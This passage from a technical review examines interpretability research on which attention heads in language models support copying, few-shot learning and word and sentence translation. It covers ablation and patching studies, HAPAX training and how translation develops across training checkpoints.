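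The successful switch was also into English, the main language of these models' training data. Patching might only have weakened the instruction to write Russian, and the model could then have defaulted to English. Replacing the heads' outputs with an average over unrelated text would help to test this. If the model still switched to English, the patched outputs might not have carried the target language.

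Dumas and colleagues had shown, by patching the entire residual stream, that it contains the information needed to switch from Chinese to Italian. But the top function-vector heads apparently don't supply enough of that information by themselves.

### One head at the top of both rankings

The two kinds of head also overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score is also the top function-vector head by a wide margin. Across all heads, the two scores have a weak positive correlation in each of the four models Feucht and colleagues tested. The correlation is strongest in the Llama models, where outliers such as this shared head probably account for much of it.

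Head 14.1 in Llama-2-7b leads both rankings, which is odd because the tests seem to measure different things. The function-vector score uses a head's average output over many prompts, so information about any single word should mostly cancel out. The concept copying score uses a name among random tokens, with no examples of a task. The head might both copy concepts and carry task information.

A head might also do one job that helps in both tests. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the kind of word that could be an answer, such as the names of capital cities, although this information wasn't enough to reproduce their full effect. A head that conveyed only "a name comes next" could therefore earn a positive concept copying score as well. The control with random tokens wouldn't detect this, since random tokens don't form names.

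A stricter control would patch the head's output from a prompt that contains a different name. If "ax" rose just as much, the head would be conveying the type of word rather than the word itself. This possibility casts more doubt on the interpretation of head 14.1 than on that of the concept heads as a group, because patching 80 concept heads made the model write a particular word. Repeating the ablations and translation patches without head 14.1 would show how much the results depend on it.

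The terminology is confusing because "concept" is also used for a different kind of head. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) identifies heads that encode a concept in the same way across prompt formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and adds up their outputs to form "concept vectors". These heads have almost no overlap with the top function-vector heads. The test measures consistent encoding across formats, not the copying of a name's later tokens, so the result isn't evidence on whether concept induction heads and function-vector heads are separate. It does show that a head can strongly affect the answer without being among those that represent the concept most consistently.

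### Training a model with less reason to copy

If function-vector heads develop from induction heads, a model that never learns to copy well should do poorly on few-shot tasks. Kerem Şahin and colleagues, including Feucht, tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing how much a model benefits from copying during training.

Training normally adjusts a language model's weights to reduce its loss at every token. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the loss wherever the last token and the correct next token have already appeared together in the text. If "Aunt Sally" has occurred once, predicting "Sally" after a second "Aunt" doesn't count toward the loss. The name comes from *hapax legomena*, linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. The rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

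The team trained two one-billion-parameter models, one normally and one with HAPAX. By the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random tokens. Learning from fewer tokens does not fully explain this gap, because a third model that ignored the same number of tokens at random copied correctly 93.5% of the time after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

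HAPAX did badly on tasks whose answer is in the prompt, but often did as well as or better than the ordinary model when the answer had to be new. These are some of the accuracies with five examples, in percent:

| Task | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| Find the person named in a sentence | 72.0 | 19.9 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
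| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Translation into English (average of eight languages) | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| All 34 tasks that call for a new answer (average) | 20.6 | 19.5 |

Some of the 34 tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model can get some questions right by repeating a label from the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples with the same answer as the question, the ordinary model's average fell to 15.1%, while HAPAX's rose to 22.1%. This shows how much the ordinary model had relied on repetition, but it exaggerates HAPAX's advantage because the remaining examples can mislead a model that tends to copy. In a sentiment task with two labels, for example, every remaining example has the wrong label.

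The translation scores are too low to support strong conclusions, but a stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored pairs of similar tokens, raised the average translation score to 7.9% while lowering accuracy on most other kinds of task. Perhaps a model translates a foreign word better when it is less likely to repeat it.

HAPAX also provides evidence about the stepping-stone theory. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Yet function-vector heads still formed, and ablations showed that they were necessary for tasks with new answers. HAPAX began to learn those tasks at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. Function-vector heads can therefore form without the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads, though a weaker form of induction might still help them develop.

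Concept heads also formed, with scores similar to those in the ordinary model. This may be because HAPAX removes most of the incentive to continue a repeated string but keeps the incentive to reuse a word in a new context. Suppose a text mentions "a waxwing" and later "the waxwing". HAPAX excludes the second "ax" and "wing" from the training loss because they follow the same tokens as before. It still includes the "w" after "the" because that pair is new, so the model can still benefit from predicting that the bird will be mentioned again.

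These results weaken the claim by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally. They also undermine one of the claim's main supports, the sudden improvement in how well models use context. On that measure, HAPAX got worse during training even as it learned few-shot tasks. The measure had mostly tracked copying. When the team excluded tokens that simple copying could predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement, and HAPAX did at least as well.

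The main comparison uses one training run for each model, although two further runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends. It shows what a model can learn without much copying, but it doesn't establish what an ordinary model does. Şahin and colleagues found that removing the top two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero, while the HAPAX model lost less. Ordinary training may therefore make few-shot learning depend on part of the induction circuit, even though a model can learn to do it without that part.

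## 2026: Translation of whole sentences, and how translation is learned

The experiments on concept heads and function-vector heads tested the translation of single words. Translating a sentence is harder because the model has to stay in the right language for many tokens and determine for itself which source word to translate next.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for the heads that make sentence translation possible. They split the task into writing in the right language, handled by "language heads", and writing something that means the same as the source, handled by "translation heads". Calling the second kind "sentence-equivalence heads" avoids confusion with the translation head of 2022.

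### Two corrupted prompts

The clean prompt gives five sentences with their translations, then a sixth sentence to translate. It contains no instruction and names no language, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Two corrupted versions each take away part of the information. In this invented example, the task is English to French:

| Prompt | "The dog is asleep" | "I lost my keys" | Information removed |
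|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Le chien dort | J'ai perdu mes clés | None |
| Mixed languages | El perro duerme | Perdi minhas chaves | Which language to write |
| Unrelated sentences | Il pleut à Lyon | Le train est en retard | That the meanings should match |

The mixed-language prompt contains only correct translations, but none is in the target language. In the other corrupted prompt, every answer is in French but translates a different sentence from the one it is paired with. To test each head, the team replaced its output on a corrupted prompt with its average output over clean prompts, then measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token rose. This test closely resembles the function-vector test of Todd and colleagues.

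Sentences raise a problem that single words don't, which is where in the answer to measure the effect. If the correct translation starts with a name such as "Simon", its first token reveals little about the language. Lasnier and colleagues therefore fed the model the correct translation token by token, once after the clean prompt and once after the corrupted one, and compared its predictions at each position i. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

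D(i) = Σ P_clean(t) × log [P_clean(t) ÷ P_corrupted(t)], over all tokens t in the vocabulary

They patched the heads at the position where D was largest, since that is where the missing information makes the most difference.

The choice of position made little difference in Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. Using the first token identified the same top two language heads, and even a random position gave similar results. Position mattered more in smaller models. A prompt with one example identified much the same heads as a prompt with five.

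### How few heads, and how separate

The tests covered 20 translation directions, between English and ten other languages, in models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama families. The languages ranged from French and Chinese to Wolof, which the models write poorly. In every direction, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, and they were largely the same ones each time. In Gemma-3-12B, that is fewer than 1% of all heads. In the smallest models, more heads were involved, including some whose patched output made the correct token less likely.

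The team measured the overlap between language heads and sentence-equivalence heads by taking the top 5% of each and calculating the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was 0.13 in Gemma-3-12B and typically below 0.2 in the other models.

An index of 0.13 means that about 23% of the heads on each list are also on the other. The two sets are therefore mostly different, but they overlap more than they would by chance, since two random lists of this size would share about 5%. Some of the shared heads may help the model use examples in general, which would raise both scores.

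### Translating without being asked

If the outputs of these heads encode the task, their averages should be able to replace the examples. To test this, the team gave the model a single sentence with no examples or instruction, and added the top heads' average outputs to the residual stream as the model generated each token.

Steering Gemma-3-12B with 1% of its heads of each kind gave an average BLEU score of 34.9 for translation out of English. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The same model scored 37.5 when given five examples, so a few vectors provided most of the benefit of the examples. Steering also worked at least as well as an explicit instruction to translate.

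Steering with only one kind of head gave much worse scores than steering with both. Lasnier and colleagues show five examples that the model was meant to translate into French. With only sentence-equivalence heads, it translated all five sensibly, but two into Chinese and one into Spanish. With only language heads, it always wrote in French, but two of its answers were just "Vrai" ("True").

The other three answers were good French translations, even though the team chose the examples to illustrate failures. A bare sentence and a push towards French may sometimes be enough to suggest translation, or the language heads may also carry some information about the task, since their averages come from intact translation prompts. The examples therefore show a less complete separation between language and task than the average scores suggest.

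### What removing the heads does

For the ablations, the team restored the instruction to translate and set the outputs of the top heads to zero. Removing 1% of the language heads was enough to make Gemma-3-12B fail to write in the target language when translating out of English, and it switched between several languages within one sentence. Removing sentence-equivalence heads degraded translation more gradually, and the model often repeated the source sentence or translated it badly.

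The results were reversed for translation into English. Removing sentence-equivalence heads did severe damage, while removing language heads lowered quality more slowly. The model kept writing English in both cases. The paper suggests that English is the default for a model trained mostly on English text, so the language heads are needed mainly to override it. Removing the same number of random heads did less damage.

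This default supports the earlier caution about patching function-vector heads, where the clearest change of output language was a switch to English. The language heads are better evidence that attention heads can carry a target language, because steering with them also produced other languages. *Focusing on Language*, which used a different method on three models, also found language-specific heads that guide the output towards a target language.

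### An instruction to keep the meaning

The vectors from sentence-equivalence heads also work across translation directions. For example, when a vector made from English–Chinese prompts was combined with a language vector for French, the model translated into French about as well as before. Wolof was the main exception.

Comparing the vectors directly supports the same conclusion. The average outputs of Gemma-3-12B's top sentence-equivalence head had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9 across most translation directions, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The average outputs of its top language head were similar mainly when the target languages were the same or related, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Decoding language vectors from Gemma-3-4B into tokens gave "French" and "Québec" for French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili. The sentence-equivalence vectors gave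 an apparently meaningless mixture of scripts, including "Pérez" and "Pokémon", and many of the same tokens appeared for different translation directions.

The sentence-equivalence vector is an average over many sentences, so it can't contain the meaning of any particular one. It must instead add something like "say the same thing again", and the model has to get the meaning from elsewhere. Patching concept heads, by contrast, changed which word the model wrote. The 2022 translation head differs from both. It attended to particular words in the source sentence and, as Olsson and colleagues noted, to the right places in repeated random tokens.

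The sentence-equivalence heads most resemble function-vector heads in both method and effect. Some of them could also carry the content of the current sentence, but a test based on averages would not detect this.

Lasnier and colleagues compared their heads with three earlier sets. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) ranked heads in Llama-2-7b by their importance for translating single words. Four of its top five were language heads in the new test. That makes sense, because the earlier study corrupted its prompts by altering the instruction or removing the target language. But its top-ranked head, 31.8, had almost no effect in the new test. A 2024 study by Wang, Li and colleagues was a closer match for meaning. Three of its top five heads were among the new top five sentence-equivalence heads for English to Chinese.

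None of the third set, the "token alignment heads", appeared among the new heads. The team attributes this to the two methods looking for different things. A head that attends to a new source word at each step will write something different each time, so averaging its output will remove most of that information. The comparison didn't include concept heads, although both teams studied Llama-2-7b.

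### Token alignment heads

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, looked for heads that connect each word of a translation to its source, which makes these heads the nearest modern counterpart of the 2022 translation head. Their Translation Score checks every token the model writes and asks whether the head's strongest attention falls on the matching token in the source sentence:

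Translation Score(h) = tokens where the head attends most to the matching source token ÷ all tokens that have a matching source token

When the model is translating "le chien aboie" and is about to write "barks", a token alignment head should attend most strongly to "aboie". If the head does this for 30 of 100 such tokens, its score is 0.3.

Computing the score requires a record of which words match. According to an unofficial summary of *Token Alignment Heads*, GPT-4o supplied this record, and a head counted as a token alignment head if it scored above 0.1. A head could therefore qualify even if it attended most to a token other than the matching one nearly nine times out of ten. In every model, fewer than 8% of heads qualified, and most of these were in the middle layers.

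Liu and colleagues found such heads in every model they studied, and the heads were largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. The damage to other multilingual tasks varied.

According to the summary, Llama-3.1-8B copied the English source word for word when the team removed its top 30 token alignment heads. Feucht and colleagues saw the opposite when they removed token induction heads, which made models paraphrase text they should have repeated. Together, the two results fit the idea of separate routes better than either does alone. However, they come from different models and different ways of choosing heads, and a model might also copy its input by default if it no longer processes the prompt as a translation task.

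These heads find the right word without an identical token to match, a part of the [A*][B*] rule that the tests on concept heads did not cover. In the concept copying test, the names followed repeated random tokens, and the vocabulary lists were numbered, so exact matching could locate the right word in both. In an ordinary sentence, the model has to find "aboie" without such a token. The ablations indicate that these heads matter for translation.

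They don't establish how the heads find the word. A fuzzy induction head would match "dog" to "chien" and attend to the word after it. This works when both languages use the same word order, but it fails when translating "le chat noir" as "the black cat". After "the", the head would attend to "chat", but the next English word is "black". A head that attends to "noir" must be using something else, perhaps a prediction of what should come next. A head could also do fairly well by moving through the source sentence at a steady pace, making little use of meaning. Scoring heads separately on words that change order would help distinguish these possibilities.

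The Translation Score doesn't require a head to pass the random-token test either. Some token alignment heads may be induction heads, as the 2022 translation head was, but others may not be.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses these heads to translate speech before the speaker has finished. Gemma-4 E4B drafts the translation a few words at a time, and the system checks each drafted word using the eight heads with the highest Translation Scores for that language pair. It keeps the word only if the heads' attention within the source points to words the speaker has already said, with a tolerance of one word; otherwise, it waits.

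It beat the baseline systems for German and Italian, with mixed results for Chinese. The baselines also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the heads. A more informative result is that the selected heads placed only about 17% of their attention on the source, yet the position where it peaked was still a usable guide. In this model, the heads were concentrated in late layers rather than middle ones.

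### Retrieving an answer in another language

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to long documents. It started from "retrieval heads", which other researchers had found by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking the model about it. As the model repeats the sentence, a retrieval head attends most strongly to the token the model is about to copy.

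In the new version, the text is usually in English but the answer has to be in another language. A head scores a hit when the model writes a token and the head attends most to the English word that the token translates. Patel and colleagues call heads that do this retrieval-transition heads. They used another language model to match the words. Compared with human annotation of 1,644 Chinese tokens, that model found 89% of the real matches, but only 67% of the matches it reported were right.

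In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 retrieval heads and the top 15 retrieval-transition heads had only two heads in common for German and none for Afrikaans. The two top-50 lists shared about half their heads, compared with about three for random lists. So the most specialised heads differ, but many others do both jobs. The best retrieval-transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, and the best retrieval heads were closer to the end of the model.

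Exact matches may have raised some of the scores. The tests used only three hidden sentences, which mention "WMO", "Chaoyang Park" and "Espresso", and these terms are almost unchanged in German. But exact matches can't explain the results for Chinese, which shares almost nothing with the English text. The top heads also ranked similarly across languages, so most of these heads probably connect words by meaning.

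The team then masked 25 heads at a time and tested the models with the question and answer in the same language. Some results for Llama-3.1-8B follow. The maths scores are percentages of correct answers, and the reading score measures word overlap with the right answer.

| Test | Intact | Random heads masked | Retrieval heads masked | Retrieval-transition heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, average of four languages | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
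| Maths problems in English | 73.2 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 3.6 |
| Finding answers in German passages | 31.1 | 33.0 | 26.1 | 29.4 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that retrieval-transition heads connect the model's internal, language-independent reasoning to the language it has to write in. The German passages fit this fairly well, since the answer can be copied unchanged. But on English passages, masking retrieval-transition heads did more harm than masking retrieval heads.

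The collapse on English maths is harder to explain. If the internal representation is close to English, as the team assumed when it used English text to find the heads, writing English should need little conversion. The masked models also often produced repetitive or nonsensical text. For Qwen2.5-7B on German exam questions, such text accounted for 64% of the failures the team examined after masking retrieval-transition heads, compared with 13% after masking retrieval heads. The retrieval-transition heads are clearly important, but the damage is too broad to be evidence that they specialise in matching words across languages.

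### Is there a shared language in the middle?

Heads can match words across languages only if the words have similar representations. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models convert a sentence into features shared across languages and then write the translation from those features. "Interlingua" is an older machine translation term for a language-neutral representation used as an intermediate step between two languages.

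Their patching experiment complements the one on sentence-equivalence heads. Lasnier and colleagues changed the examples and left the sentence to be translated alone. Brinton and colleagues kept the examples and changed the sentence. They took one correct translation r and compared how likely the model found it after the matching source sentence and after an unrelated one:

M = log P(r | matching source) − log P(r | unrelated source)

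They then estimated how much each head contributed to M at the last token before the translation begins. A head that only carries the instruction to translate should contribute little, because both prompts require a translation. Heads that contribute substantially must carry information about the sentence's content, so this test is closer to the concept copying score.

Several heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56 translation directions among eight languages, and their effects nearly always went the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, these heads were in layers 13 and 14 of 32. Concept heads tend to be in a similar part of the model, so they may be the same heads. Ranking Llama-3.1-8B's heads by concept copying score would show whether they are.

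The team also repeated the test with the source and target in the same language, so the right answer was a copy of the sentence. The top translation heads had much smaller effects in this version. The two-route account predicts this result if literal copying can take over when no translation is needed.

The method may exaggerate the difference, though. Patching every head separately would have taken too long, so the team estimated each effect from the slope of M:

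effect of a head ≈ slope of M × (its output with the matching source − its output with the unrelated source)

They measured the slope with the matching source in place. When a model copies a sentence from its prompt, it is often almost certain of each token, so the log-probability barely responds to small changes. Every head would then look unimportant for copying, including the heads that do the copying. Patching the top heads directly on both tasks would avoid this problem.

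Removing the ten heads that most favoured the correct translation lowered BLEU by about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers. It also made the models worse at telling right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a single language, with a smaller effect on judging grammar. A head that carries meaning could plausibly help with all of these tasks, and concept heads had also mattered for synonyms, antonyms and translation.

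The other evidence against a special mechanism for each pair of languages comes from how well the model translates. The sum of one fixed score for the source language and one for the target language accounted for 93% of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's BLEU scores, whereas special mechanisms should make some pairs translate unusually well or badly. Training the same model further on text that was mostly Xhosa, without paired translations, raised its Xhosa-to-English score from 16.8 to 24.8. Training on paired sentences raised it to 24.9.

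Both results support a shared representation, but they don't settle whether it is neutral between languages, which Dumas and colleagues and Schut and colleagues had also left open. We would also expect these results if the model represented everything in something like English, because translating into or out of that representation would still be a separate skill for each language. Brinton and colleagues expect models to use more specialised translation mechanisms as well.

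### Copying comes first

All of these studies looked mainly at finished models. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model so that they could watch translation develop. The training text covered nine languages. Half of it was English, and the rest was split equally among French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The team added no paired translations, though ordinary web text contains some by accident. They saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens, for a total of 200 checkpoints over about 37 billion tokens.

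At each checkpoint, the model translated single words after seeing five examples. The test covered 100 concepts, including nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, in all 72 combinations of source and target language. Often several answers counted as correct, such as "Tanz" and "tanzen" for "dance" in German. In a second test, the model only had to repeat the word.

Repetition developed quickly, reaching 94.1% by 9.5 billion tokens. By then the model was also over 90% accurate at judging subject–verb agreement in each of the six European languages. Translation was far behind, and the model's most common mistake was to copy.

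The copying became more precise. At first, the model often repeated a word from one of the five examples. These repetitions made up about a third of its outputs at 6.7 billion tokens and then declined. After 7.5 billion tokens, the model more often copied the word it was supposed to translate, so it had at least found the right place in the prompt.

Copying sometimes gives the right answer. "Ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian, and identical pairs like this made up 4.4% of the test. The model learned these first, followed by pairs that share some tokens. Correct translations of words with no tokens in common began to appear only at around 11 billion training tokens. Körner and colleagues use this point to divide training into a copying phase and a translation phase. Erroneous copying then fell steadily, but accuracy over all pairs was only 32.1% at the end of training.

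One error shows how the two abilities can interfere. Asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, the model wrote "irréparable" ("irreparable") instead of "erroné". It had copied the first token, "irr", and then completed it as a French word. Once it had written "irr", it could no longer produce "erroné", so even a correct representation of the meaning would have come too late. Shared tokens make some translations easy to learn, but they can also cause errors like this one.

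### Swapping layers between checkpoints

The model's answers aren't enough to determine when each part of its translation mechanism developed, because one immature part can cause errors even when the others work. To test the parts separately, the team combined layers from different checkpoints without further training. They divided the 24 layers into a bottom block (0–9), a middle block (10–15) and a top block (16–23). They were testing the hypothesis that the bottom block converts words into a shared representation, the middle block works with it, and the top block converts the result into the target language.

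| From the finished model | From an earlier checkpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom and top | Middle | 90% of final accuracy with a middle block from 18.8 billion tokens, 98% with one from 25 billion |
| Bottom and middle | Top | About the same as above for the first half of training, then slightly worse |
| Middle only | Bottom and top | No better than the earlier checkpoint |

Judging by the first row, the middle layers were nearly ready halfway through training, well before this showed in the model's translations. Körner and colleagues conclude that the mechanism for translating words without shared tokens had largely formed by the halfway point.

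The other rows make the middle block look less special. An early top block worked about as well as an early middle block, and a finished middle block alone didn't help an earlier model. Every combination that included the finished bottom block improved on the earlier checkpoint. The bottom layers may therefore have been the main limit on translation. They could have been slow to represent words from different languages in a common form, or to stop promoting copies.

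Some evidence supports the second explanation. The team used a method that attributes changes in the model's predictions to particular parameters. It identified the value projections in attention layers 0–2, which form part of the OV circuit, as promoting copying. Doubling these parameters in the finished model almost tripled the amount of copying. Halving them reduced copying of the source word and lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, mostly on words where a copied token was correct.

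Layers 6–9 had less consistent effects. Either doubling or halving the selected parameters in these layers made the model copy more from the examples, so the team thinks the layers mainly influence where it copies from. The middle block also seems to restrain copying. When the bottom and top blocks were fully trained, a middle block from early in training still produced a burst of copying around the start of the second phase, but a fully trained middle block prevented it.

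### What the order of learning adds

Körner and colleagues connect their two phases to the token and concept heads of Feucht and colleagues. The halving experiment resembles removing token heads, since it reduced copying but left most translation intact. The order of the phases also fits OLMo-2-7b, where some concept heads at first had high token copying scores.

The study tracked layers and groups of parameters, though, and didn't identify any concept heads. A layer's value projection serves all of its heads, so scaling it can't separate heads that copy tokens from heads that carry meanings. The repetition test can't separate them either, because a model can repeat a familiar word using either kind of head. Since all 200 checkpoints are public, researchers could compute the token and concept copying scores for each one and see whether concept heads appear at around 11 billion tokens.

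Copying comes first, but translation doesn't necessarily depend on it. HAPAX, whose training rewarded copying much less, still developed concept heads and translated slightly better than the ordinary model, although both did poorly. Copying may come first because it is easier to learn and useful in every language.

The timing is also specific to this model and test. Körner and colleagues trained only one model, stopped before it had converged, and note that different words or training data could move the boundary between the phases. Findings on token alignment heads suggest that much may happen later in training. The team that described those heads trained a larger model on 15 trillion tokens, and according to the summary of their work, the rapid growth of such heads came in the first 8,000 steps. If every step used the same amount of text, that is about 126 billion tokens, more than three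 times the length of the whole nine-language run. The proportion of these heads peaked at about 8% and fell to 2.6% by the end of training.
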